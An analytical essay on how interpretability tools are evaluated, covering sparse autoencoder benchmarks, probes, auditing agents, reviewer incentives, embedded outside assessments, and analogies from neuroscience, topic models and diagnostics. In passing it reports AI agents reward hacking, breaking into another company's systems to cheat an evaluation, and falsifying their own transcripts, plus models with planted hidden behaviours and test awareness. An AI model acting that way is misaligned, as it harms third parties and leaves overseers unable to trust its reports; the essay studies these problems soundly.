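Marks would rather test interpretability where nobody has the labelled examples that a probe needs. In earlier research, Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier that predicts professions from biographies. They switched off features that seemed to be about gender, without using any gender labels. This experiment led to SCR. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that this makes the task easier than it had seemed. Marks still expects the approach to be useful where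 no such shortcut exists, but this hasn't been shown yet. Any comparison depends on what each method is allowed to use, because a supervised probe usually performs best when it has thousands of labels but can't be trained without them.

### Known and unknown concepts

Smith and colleagues knew they were looking for harmful intent, and AxBench came with a list of 500 concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in an ICML position paper, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), that SAEs have done badly because the concepts were known in advance. SAEs may be a poor way to act on a known concept but a powerful way to discover concepts nobody thought to look for. They think this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones, and they propose using SAEs to audit AI systems and in the social and health sciences.

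DeepMind's team largely agrees. Researchers it supervised were using SAEs to study why language models make things up, and came across features that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. Changing these features could make a model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say it didn't know something simple. A benchmark with a fixed list of concepts would have tested for this only if its designers had already thought of it.

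Still, methods meant for discovery should be compared with alternatives too. Noticing that harmful prompts ended in brackets was a discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could make similar ones. In AuditBench, where the agent didn't know which behaviour it was looking for, the most successful tool didn't use the model's internals. Published discoveries are also a selected sample, because few people write up the times they read through features and learned nothing. A fairer test would apply several methods to the same model for the same amount of time. Judges who didn't know which method had produced each finding would then score the results, counting false leads as well as successes.

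### When the proxy comes loose from the goal

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such confessions and miss every model that lies without writing that it will. The team advises researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace it when it does.

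A research team can do this halfway through a project, but it would be harder for a conference that had made one benchmark a condition of acceptance, because hundreds of authors would already have designed their work around it. MIB's private test set makes it harder to tune a method to particular questions, but it doesn't help if the questions are the wrong ones. If developers had spent several years improving their SAEs' SCR scores with 500 features switched off, they might well have ended up with worse SAEs.

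According to DeepMind's post, Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on test awareness, uses tasks mainly as a final check. His team began that project by asking what the model would do if it thought it was in real use. If they had aimed for a high rate of misbehaviour, they could have kept trying directions until the model misbehaved, and the 8% would have meant very little. They could safely optimise the direction to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, as long as they didn't also optimise for misbehaviour.

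Other critics think that understanding is a result in itself. A commenter on DeepMind's post says that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But they suspect that interpretability already has plenty because researchers enjoy it.

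They do expect curiosity-driven work to end in a test, but the test can be a prediction. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, then removing it should make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. This definition of a task is broad enough to remove much of the disagreement. It would include Wang and colleagues' prediction that a second mention of Mary would cause GPT-2 to make mistakes, even though that prediction has no practical use. The remaining dispute is over which questions are worth answering, and reviewers already have a score for significance.

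### Which claims can a task result support?

Suppose a classifier calls too many dogs beagles when they are standing on a lawn. Researchers find a neuron that they think detects grass and delete it, and the error rate on new photographs of dogs on lawns falls from 20% to 8%. Someone else retrains the classifier with 500 extra photographs and gets the error rate down to 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

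If the researchers claimed to have found the best repair, the retrained classifier disproves the claim, and reviewers should ask for this comparison whenever a paper makes one like it. If they claimed that the neuron contributes to the errors, the fall from 20% to 8% is good evidence, and the success of retraining is irrelevant. The claim that the neuron detects grass needs different evidence, because deleting a neuron that detects anything green would have reduced the errors just as much. The researchers could test whether the neuron detects grass or the color green by showing the classifier dogs on green carpets and on brown grass.

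If deleting the neuron had changed nothing, the repair would have failed. But the neuron might still have detected grass and had backups that compensated for its deletion, like the attention heads in GPT-2.

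## How did these norms affect which safety tools were built?

In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) complained that machine learning conferences would publish algorithms claimed to be interpretable, but not research on the foundations of such claims. Papers often claimed interpretability without defining it, and some offered an attractive visualisation as proof. Hardly anyone had asked doctors what they wanted to know. Lipton blamed incentives, since careers depended on technical work and technical conferences seldom published position papers.

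This complaint is about what conferences publish, but it suggests a stronger claim, that researchers build what reviewers can score. Reviewers can quickly judge a method that beats last year's score. They have no such score for a tool meant to find faults nobody has thought of, so fewer researchers would build one. That would be bad for AI safety, where the most dangerous faults may be ones nobody has listed.

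The stronger claim is true only if reviewers like numbers, authors choose projects with reviewers in mind, and authors pass over tools they would otherwise have built. The last two conditions are hard to observe directly, but the history of particular tools gives some clues.

The part of the complaint about publishing was soon out of date. NeurIPS published the weight-randomisation tests for saliency maps in 2018 and ROAR in 2019, both of which examine the foundations of interpretability claims. ICML now publishes position papers.

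### Saliency maps and unknown faults

Saliency maps don't fit the claim well, even though researchers produced many of them and compared them on the same few image collections. The survey by Barez and colleagues dates the plain gradient map to 2014, and SmoothGrad and integrated gradients to 2017. The best-known tests came afterwards, so the wish to do well on them can't explain why anyone built these methods. At the time, the picture was most of what authors could show reviewers, as Lipton had noticed.

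Tools that look for unknown faults were scarcer. For their 2023 tests with planted trojans, Casper and colleagues used 16 saliency methods but only seven existing methods that generate images to reveal triggers, though one team's selection is a rough guide to what existed. The team introduced two more image-generating methods in the same paper as the benchmark, as one would expect if people build tools once they can score them.

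A tool can be hard to build for the same reason it is hard to score. A saliency map needs only a classifier, a photograph and a little computation, but a tool for finding unknown faults needs a network that has faults and somebody who can recognise a fault when the tool finds one. An engineer who had never submitted a paper to a conference would face the same difficulty, so the scarcity of these tools is weak evidence of reviewers' influence.

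### Sparse autoencoders and the trade-off

Sparse autoencoders are a better test case, because researchers proposed several designs in quick succession and compared them on the same graph. To train a standard SAE, they minimise the sum of two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is an activation from the language model, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and f lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to interpret but the reconstruction worse. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of each design at different levels of sparsity and plot reconstruction quality against the average number of active features. They consider one design better than another if it reconstructs better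 at every level.

The second term also makes the SAE give features less than their true strength, which is called shrinkage. For example, if a feature should have strength 1 and λ is also 1, the SAE minimises (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1/2, half the true strength.

Google DeepMind's *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) proposed a gated design to reduce shrinkage, the underestimation of feature activations caused by the L1 penalty. Two months later, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) introduced the TopK design. DeepMind followed with JumpReLU in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), and *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) modified TopK.

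| Design | What it changes | Reconstruction at equal sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Gated (April 2024) | One calculation decides which features are active and another decides how strongly; the penalty applies only to the first | Better than the standard design; needs about half as many active features for similar quality |
| TopK (June 2024) | Keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty | Better than the standard design, about level with Gated |
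| JumpReLU (July 2024) | Ignores a feature below a learned threshold, and penalises the number of active features instead of their strength | Better than Gated, at least as good as TopK |
| BatchTopK (December 2024) | Fixes the average number of active features, so some inputs can use more than others | Better than TopK, about level with JumpReLU |

These researchers knew that the trade-off was a proxy. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by reserving a separate feature for each, but would explain nothing.

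SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, includes a test for a more realistic failure called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. An SAE can activate one feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammals except pigs". This improves its sparsity, but anyone who uses the second feature to find texts about mammals will miss the ones about pigs.

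Even the reconstruction score can make an SAE look better than it is. Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, and measured how much worse GPT-4 became at predicting text. On the usual scale, where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%, the SAE scored 98.2%. But with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. Setting the activations to zero does so much damage that almost any SAE looks good by comparison.

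According to Karvonen and colleagues, the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity dominated SAE development, and many researchers defaulted to it because the other available tests were narrow. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a large set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, called the trade-off a canonical metric when explaining its choice of TopK. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* also describes graphs of reconstruction against sparsity as the typical comparison, but considers them insufficient because they don't show how well an SAE extracts a model's concepts.

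### Did reviewers cause the contest?

Researchers competed on what they could measure, but it is less clear that reviewers had much to do with it. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU all came out between April and July 2024, too close together for the later designs to have been responses to conference decisions on the earlier ones. ICLR 2025 included TopK as an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers receive. By then the paper had been public for about ten months, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK were already out.

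A paper could evidently do well at ICLR with broader evidence, though authors may have guessed what reviewers would want. ICLR had already accepted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) relied on automated interpretability scores and on the indirect-object task, where their features located the cause of the model's answers more precisely than earlier methods did. Gao and colleagues also looked beyond the trade-off. They checked, for example, whether single features matched 61 known concepts and whether a simple pattern of words could explain when a feature was active.

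A simpler explanation is that reconstruction error is already in the loss function, so measuring it takes no extra work, and it clearly favors one method, which other measures often didn't. A small blinded study was inconclusive about whether people found Gated features more or less interpretable than standard ones. JumpReLU, TopK and Gated features also scored about equally on interpretability in both human and automated ratings. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues call qualities like interpretability "less quantifiable".

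Chanin's later audit of SAEBench supports this explanation. Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly and consistently than any other measure. When the SAEs were similar, different measures ranked them almost independently (average correlation 0.08). A developer choosing between two versions will tend to use the measure that clearly separates them, even if no reviewer sees the result.

SAEs that score similarly on the convenient measure can still differ in ways that matter. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes SAEs trained to preserve the language model's predictions. They preserved these about as well as other SAEs but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests, including absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which date from 2024, had the opposite profile, so some researchers were willing to build a design that scored worse on the standard measure. *Sign-Aware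 Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still treats the trade-off behind that measure as a core tension in SAE training, but notes that people who study evaluation want comparisons on a broader set of measures.

### An SAE paper without reviewers

If reviewers were responsible for the narrow measures, research that bypassed peer review should look different. Anthropic's SAE research, which it published on its own website, gave much more space to examples of individual features than the conference papers did, but it did not include a greater number of practical tests.

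Casper (2024) made this criticism in *EIS XIII*, a forum post about an Anthropic paper from May 2024 that extracted features from a large commercial model. Casper had published ten predictions about the paper before it came out, and judged that it fulfilled three. For example, the paper included a proof of concept for a useful task, but did not find and remove a harmful behaviour better than existing methods could. Casper thought the paper contained brilliant experiments but relied on cherry-picked demonstrations, made no serious comparison with other methods and oversold its results. Casper added that peer review would normally reduce such problems, and that Anthropic didn't take part in it. Casper also raised the suspicion that the research served Anthropic's image more than safety.

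Some commenters thought this too harsh. They noted that the paper and its senior researcher, Chris Olah, had been open about how much remained unsolved. They also thought it worth knowing whether SAEs work on large models at all, which outsiders couldn't test. Another commenter asked why steering the model with SAE features didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that a fair test would fix a list of edits in advance and compare SAEs with the many other ways of making those edits, but conceded that SAEs' large upfront cost would make the comparison awkward.

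Later results on steering and on detecting harmful requests showed that Casper was right about the missing comparison. But the episode suggests that reviewers did not cause the omission, since Anthropic published without practical tests even though no reviewer had discouraged it from running them. If Casper is right about peer review, conference reviewers might even have asked for some.

### Probes and auditing tools

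Researchers have built many probes and auditing tools in recent years. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to work that began around 2015 and flourished between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers tested whether a layer's activations contained, say, the parts of speech in a sentence. Probes need only labelled examples, and linguists had plenty of those, so the popularity of probes did not depend on the arrival of models with planted answers.

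The purpose has changed. In September 2026 the interpretability startup Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking*, which presents probes for a signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking (getting the reward by cheating instead of doing the task). The probes are meant to catch cheating as it happens, across large numbers of model outputs. The announcement opens with an incident from July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire may have started the work before the incident, but its stated motive is a problem that developers have, not a planted benchmark.

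Auditing agents fit the claim better. The agent in AuditBench made sense only because Sheshadri and colleagues had models with planted hidden behaviors to run it on. They refined their tools on some of those models, so the test directly shaped the tools. But SAEs and steering, two of the methods they gave the agent, existed before the benchmark. And because the same researchers built the agent and the benchmark together, the timing is not evidence that one led to the other. Both may have come from the same worry about models with hidden aims.

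### Laboratories, models and money

Three of the four SAE designs in the table came from Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose researchers could work on what their employers considered important. DeepMind's interpretability team later turned away from SAEs because of disappointing results in its own experiments, rather than conference rejections. A few such decisions can redirect much of a small field, because outside researchers depend on the code and trained SAEs that the laboratories release.

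Which tools get built also depends on which models are available. Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench around Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, all small models with public weights. Only OpenAI could train an SAE on GPT-4, and it used 40 billion tokens (pieces of text).

Some tools also need access to training data. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that releases its models with their training data and code, described how Goodfire had used these releases to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. Outsiders can't do this with a model whose training data are secret, even if reviewers would like to see it.

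Money also matters, though there is less evidence about its effects. In November 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, in which Anthropic is an investor. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with the startup several times during the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The prospect of a sale this large gives a startup a strong reason to build what AI developers want, whether or not the result would make a good conference paper. However, one abandoned purchase is not enough to show that funding determined which tools exist.

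### What citations and surveys can tell

The best citation study in this area, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), measures how interpretability and analysis research affects the rest of natural language processing, rather than how these norms affected which safety tools were built. It covers all papers from two large conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, plus every paper that cited them or that they cited, for a total of 185,384 papers. It also includes a survey of 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

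Interpretability papers received more citations from outside the subfield than from inside it, though the exact proportions are uncertain because a classifier assigned most papers to their subfields. Of the outside papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, more than a third proposed a new method. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield were not strongly influenced by any interpretability work. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability research, and those who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than others did.

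This counts against a crude version of the causal claim, that reviewers reward methods nobody else can use. It can't test the more careful version, because citations don't show why anyone built a tool. Mosbach and colleagues also left out NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, forums and lab blogs, so they missed most of the places where SAE research appeared.

When Mosbach and colleagues asked in a survey what was missing from interpretability research, 25% of answers mentioned a unified big picture, and another 10% mentioned the lack of agreement on trustworthy methods, which makes it unclear how to evaluate the work. One respondent said the field's idea of usefulness had been determined "by extrinsic sociological factors in the broader field of AI". That is close to saying that the norms affected which tools were built, but it is one person's opinion, and the survey didn't ask authors whether they had ever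 dropped a project because reviewers wouldn't know how to judge it.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

Better evidence is possible, because each cause should leave different traces.

| If this was the main cause | Someone should be able to find |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' preferences | Authors who abandon a kind of tool after a rejection, or who say they avoided it because they expected one |
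| Laboratories' priorities | Whole teams changing tools at once, without a new benchmark or a change in reviewing |
| Available models and compute | New tools soon after the release of models that make them possible, and few tools for closed models |
| Funding | Projects that start after a grant or investment and follow the funder's interests |
| Ease of measurement | The same measures in internal reports and blog posts as in conference papers |

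ICLR's public reviews of rejected papers would be a good place to start. A researcher could follow rejected interpretability papers for two years and record whether the authors resubmitted the same tool, added a benchmark or gave up. The comparison group would be accepted papers with similar scores. This would miss projects that nobody started, so the researcher would also need to ask authors about those in interviews, preferably without leading questions about reviewers.

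In the published reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ROAR and the indirect-object circuit paper, reviewers asked for more methods, better separation between scores and more careful wording. These requests can change a paper, but they came after the authors had chosen what to build. If reviewers influence that choice, it is mainly because authors anticipate what reviewers will want from their next paper.

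Researchers tend to improve what they can easily measure, and on present evidence this explanation of which tools were built is easier to defend than one that depends on reviewers. Reviewers may strengthen the tendency, and a conference that demanded better measures might weaken it, but the competition among sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could probably have happened without reviewers.

### Which tools do outside assessors use?

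Companies deciding whether to release a model, and the organisations that check their work, don't need a conference to approve their tools. Much recent outside assessment has relied on models' behaviour and written reasoning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it access to the model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and answered a questionnaire. METR did not list access to the model's activations. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

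The investigation of the July break-in followed the same pattern. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report. The agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts. METR found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts.

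This is a good argument for evidence that the agents can't edit so easily, but it doesn't show that interpretability tools would have provided that evidence. DeepMind's team has written that most existing techniques work poorly on long tasks carried out by agents, as Henry acknowledges. METR also couldn't query the main model involved, so better tools would not have helped METR much without better access.

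Interpretability has since gained an official role. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four outside organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will use their platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Goodfire will publish some findings as the work progresses, but its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

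In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals limit what readers can judge. Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as an employee, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

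Different people judge the work under each arrangement. Apollo's readers can at least check whether its evidence supports its conclusions, much as a conference reviewer would. Goodfire's findings have to satisfy engineers who want to repair a training run. Those engineers may not care whether a probe explains anything or whether another explanation fits equally well, but they can apply the fix and see whether the model stops cheating. This test is demanding in its way, and few conference reviewers could run it.

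But the customer is also the company under assessment. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes OpenAI getting more help with interpretability. He also notes the report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer, which is some evidence of its independence. Outsiders will know only what Goodfire publishes, and engineers satisfied with a fix have little reason to write up the comparisons a sceptical reader would want.

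The probes will be harder to judge if they flag nothing throughout a training run, because the model may have behaved well or the probes may have missed something. OpenAI's researchers could test the probes on a copy of the model with a planted form of cheating, but probes that detect planted cheating may not detect cheating that develops on its own.

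## How do other fields judge claims they cannot check directly?

Doctors sometimes have to interpret a negative test result when no better test exists to confirm it. Neuroscientists, psychologists, evolutionary biologists and people who use statistics to sort large text collections also have to judge claims without known correct answers. Each field adopted some of its standards after discovering that its usual methods could go badly wrong.

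Furman, who studies deep learning, argues that interpretability researchers should take their standards from the natural sciences rather than from the rest of machine learning. People who build image classifiers or coding assistants can get by with weak statistics because public benchmarks soon show which ideas don't work. Interpretability has no such benchmarks, so researchers with the same habits can believe a false explanation for a long time, and others then have to spend time debunking it. Furman wants researchers to ask before they publish how they could be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it.

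Researchers can make their own benchmark by planting known mechanisms in networks. Furman welcomes such tests but doesn't think they are reliable enough to justify relaxing other standards, and the problems with planted models and SAE benchmarks support this view. But the fields Furman suggests as examples to follow include neuroscience, which has had its own serious trouble with false findings.

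### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in the brain while someone does a task. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and researchers run a statistical test on each voxel to see whether its signal differs between the task and rest. They have no independent record of which voxels really respond.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. Of the 8,064 voxels they tested, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

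At this threshold, a voxel that doesn't respond at all still passes one time in a thousand. If the voxels are independent, the false positives add up as follows:

- Expected number among 8,064 voxels: 8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8
- Chance of at least one: 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴ ≈ 99.97%
- Expected number in a typical full scan of 130,000 voxels: 130

Sixteen is twice the expected number. If voxels were independent, that many would appear only about 1% of the time, but neighbouring voxels are correlated, partly because researchers blur the images slightly before testing them. Noise that pushes one voxel over the threshold tends to push its neighbours over too, so false positives appear in clusters, which look more like a finding than scattered dots would.

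Researchers can correct for the number of tests in two main ways. They can limit the chance of even one false positive in the whole scan, most simply by dividing the threshold by the number of tests (0.05 / 8,064 is about six in a million). Or they can limit the expected share of false positives among the voxels they report, which misses fewer real responses. Bennett and colleagues tried a method of each kind, and neither found any significant voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

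All the major fMRI software already included such corrections. In a longer paper with the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted how many studies from 2008 had used one. In five journals, 347 of 490 had (71%), but at one conference poster session only nine of 42 researchers had. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers didn't want to put their results at risk. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, they estimated that 25–40% of published studies were uncorrected when they presented the salmon, and 10% by the time it won them an Ig Nobel prize. The salmon may have contributed to the drop, but other critics were making the same point, so it's hard to say how much.

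Interpretability researchers should also correct for multiple tests when they search a network. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLP layers, and someone who tests each for a response to legal texts at p < 0.001 should expect about 37 false positives. They can quickly run the network on 10,000 more texts to see which neurons still respond, whereas neuroscientists can't usually collect data so easily. Noise is therefore a smaller problem in interpretability than in neuroscience, but many false findings in interpretability would remain however much data researchers collected.

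### A random network in the scanner

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, gave the language model BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing. They trained a probe on its activations for sentences from film reviews, and the probe distinguished positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

Their remedy is to compare the trained network with randomised copies of itself instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to B copies and calculates

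p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

One test compared a trained BERT with 20 random copies. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but none of those results was statistically distinguishable from the results on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did better, and their results on the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies.

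The sentiment result is weaker than it looks. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the usual 0.05 threshold only if it beats every copy. A strict correction for multiple tests would divide that threshold by BERT's 12 layers, and meeting it would take at least 239 copies. The later layers did have a larger lead over the random copies, and a test with more copies might have confirmed the difference.

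The dead salmon's active voxels were noise, and a second scan would probably have picked out different ones. A probe's accuracy on a randomised BERT is real and repeatable, because the network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and the probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. It is a mistake to conclude from this accuracy that BERT learned something about sentiment. The SAEs that found describable features in random language models led to the same kind of error. Correcting for multiple tests would not prevent it, so interpretability research also needs comparisons with randomised networks.

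Méloux and colleagues consider even this a very low bar. The salmon's problem had a routine fix, whereas in interpretability several incompatible explanations often fit the same network. They want researchers to specify which questions about the network an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. An explanation e then has an average error of

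L(e) = E[ D(q(C), Sₑ(q)) ]

Here q is a question drawn from the chosen set, q(C) is the true answer for the network on the chosen inputs, Sₑ(q) is the explanation's answer, and D measures the difference between the two answers. If only one explanation has the lowest error, researchers can in principle identify it with enough evidence. If several tie, they should report that uncertainty, much as clinical researchers report a confidence interval for a trial.

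This would help reviewers compare two papers that find different circuits for one behaviour, because the papers may answer different questions. But researchers choose the questions under this framework, and if they choose easy ones, they can get an explanation that is unique and precise but uninteresting.

### A chip that engineers already understand

Even with perfect data, neuroscience's methods might not lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

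"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated chip and recorded whether each of three video games still drew its first frame. Nearly half the transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, and none is specialised for a game, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some were "Donkey Kong transistors".

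The other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had no direct role in setting it. A method for inferring which regions influence one another found some true connections and got others wrong. Reducing the whole chip's activity to six patterns produced a few that matched its clock and its signal for switching between reading and writing. An engineer would recognise these signals but learn little about how the chip computes.

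Jonas and Kording compared the methods' results with what a student of electrical engineering knows, without scoring the methods, and judged that the results fell well short. They acknowledge that a team that could choose which program the chip ran might have done better. They add that it would have helped to know that processors contain adders, because they could then have looked for one. They suggest that neuroscientists try their methods on such a chip before trusting them on brains, though this is not an established requirement.

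The experiment carries over to neural networks almost directly. Deleting a neuron and finding that the classifier now fails only on dogs is like finding a Donkey Kong transistor. The neuron may detect a texture that happens to matter most for dogs, and a researcher could mistake it for a dog detector. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing inputs that isolate one computation, as Wang and colleagues did when they changed only the names in a sentence.

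Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw more detailed rules from neuroscience. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object, so information can be present without being used. An intervention can show that a part matters, but its effect also depends on how the rest of the system reacts. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon recover their song.

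One of their examples suggests how to handle backups like those in GPT-2. Before a mouse moves, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both, it did not recover in time. The comparison showed that each half can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would have left several explanations possible. Interpretability researchers can make many such comparisons easily, since they can silence any combination of attention heads and then restore them exactly.

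### Topic models and the word that doesn't belong

A topic model sorts a large collection of texts into topics without labels. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and the researcher reads the most probable words and decides what the topic is about. There is no correct list to compare the model's topics with. Researchers used to hold back some texts, measure how much probability the model gave to the words in them, and show readers a few topics that looked sensible.

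*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people could make sense of the topics. In its word-intrusion test, a person sees a topic's five most probable words shuffled together with an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. Most people pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If a topic has no clear theme, they have to guess. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

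They applied the test to three types of model with 50, 100 or 150 topics each, trained on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. Eight people did each task. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen text best. With 150 topics, for example, it gave the words of unseen Wikipedia articles about 4% more probability on average than its nearest rival. But people generally had the most trouble finding the intruder in its topics. In one topic from another model, seven of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder among words about politics, although it was one of the topic's top words.

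The test may have been unfair to the correlated topic model. Chang and colleagues point out that this model allows topics to be related, so the intruder might have come from a closely related topic and been harder to spot. But across all the models, those that predicted better tended to get lower scores from people, so the old measure was at best a poor guide to whether topics made sense.

Chang and colleagues suggested building an automatic stand-in for human judgement, and researchers did. The most common one scores topics highly when their words often occur near each other in a large collection of text. It agreed fairly well with people on the models of the time. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that each claimed that a newer, neural type of model produced more coherent topics. None of the papers had tested the topics systematically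 with people.

Hoyle and colleagues compared an automatic score for topic models with human judgments. One neural model scored clearly higher than a classical model and another neural model, but human judgments didn't show the same clear lead. The top-scoring model did better on word intrusion, while the classical model did better when people rated topics directly. Some of the largest disagreements came from topics in *New York Times* articles.

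| Some of the topic's top words | Automatic score | Average rating by people (1–3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| city, mayor, state, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The automatic score is higher for specialised words that always appear together, such as abbreviations from company reports. But people were sometimes wrong too. The words in the second row come from property listings, so they belong together in this newspaper, but most people without that context couldn't find the intruder. Hoyle and colleagues concluded that the human tests also needed rethinking, and should use readers who know the material.

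This history is a warning about the auto-interpretability score for SAE features, since scores that match human judgments on one generation of models can fail to match them on the next. Word intrusion would suit claims that people can understand a feature. A researcher could show people five texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and ask them to find the odd one out. This would not test whether the network uses the feature, and features from a random network that respond to a single word would score very well.

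### Diagnosis without a perfect test

Researchers usually measure a medical test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a gold standard, a test they treat as always right. A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. Some diseases, including tuberculosis and influenza, have no gold standard.

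Judging a test against an imperfect reference test as if the reference were perfect can make the test look worse than it is. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated a disease that half the patients had. Growing the bacteria in a laboratory culture typically detected 65% of infections and gave a negative result for 99% of healthy people. The antibody tests also had a sensitivity of 65%, but a specificity of 90%. At these rates, about 26% of patients with a negative culture are infected. When an antibody test correctly detects one of these infections, it is counted as a false positive, so the test's specificity appears to be 76% instead of 90%.

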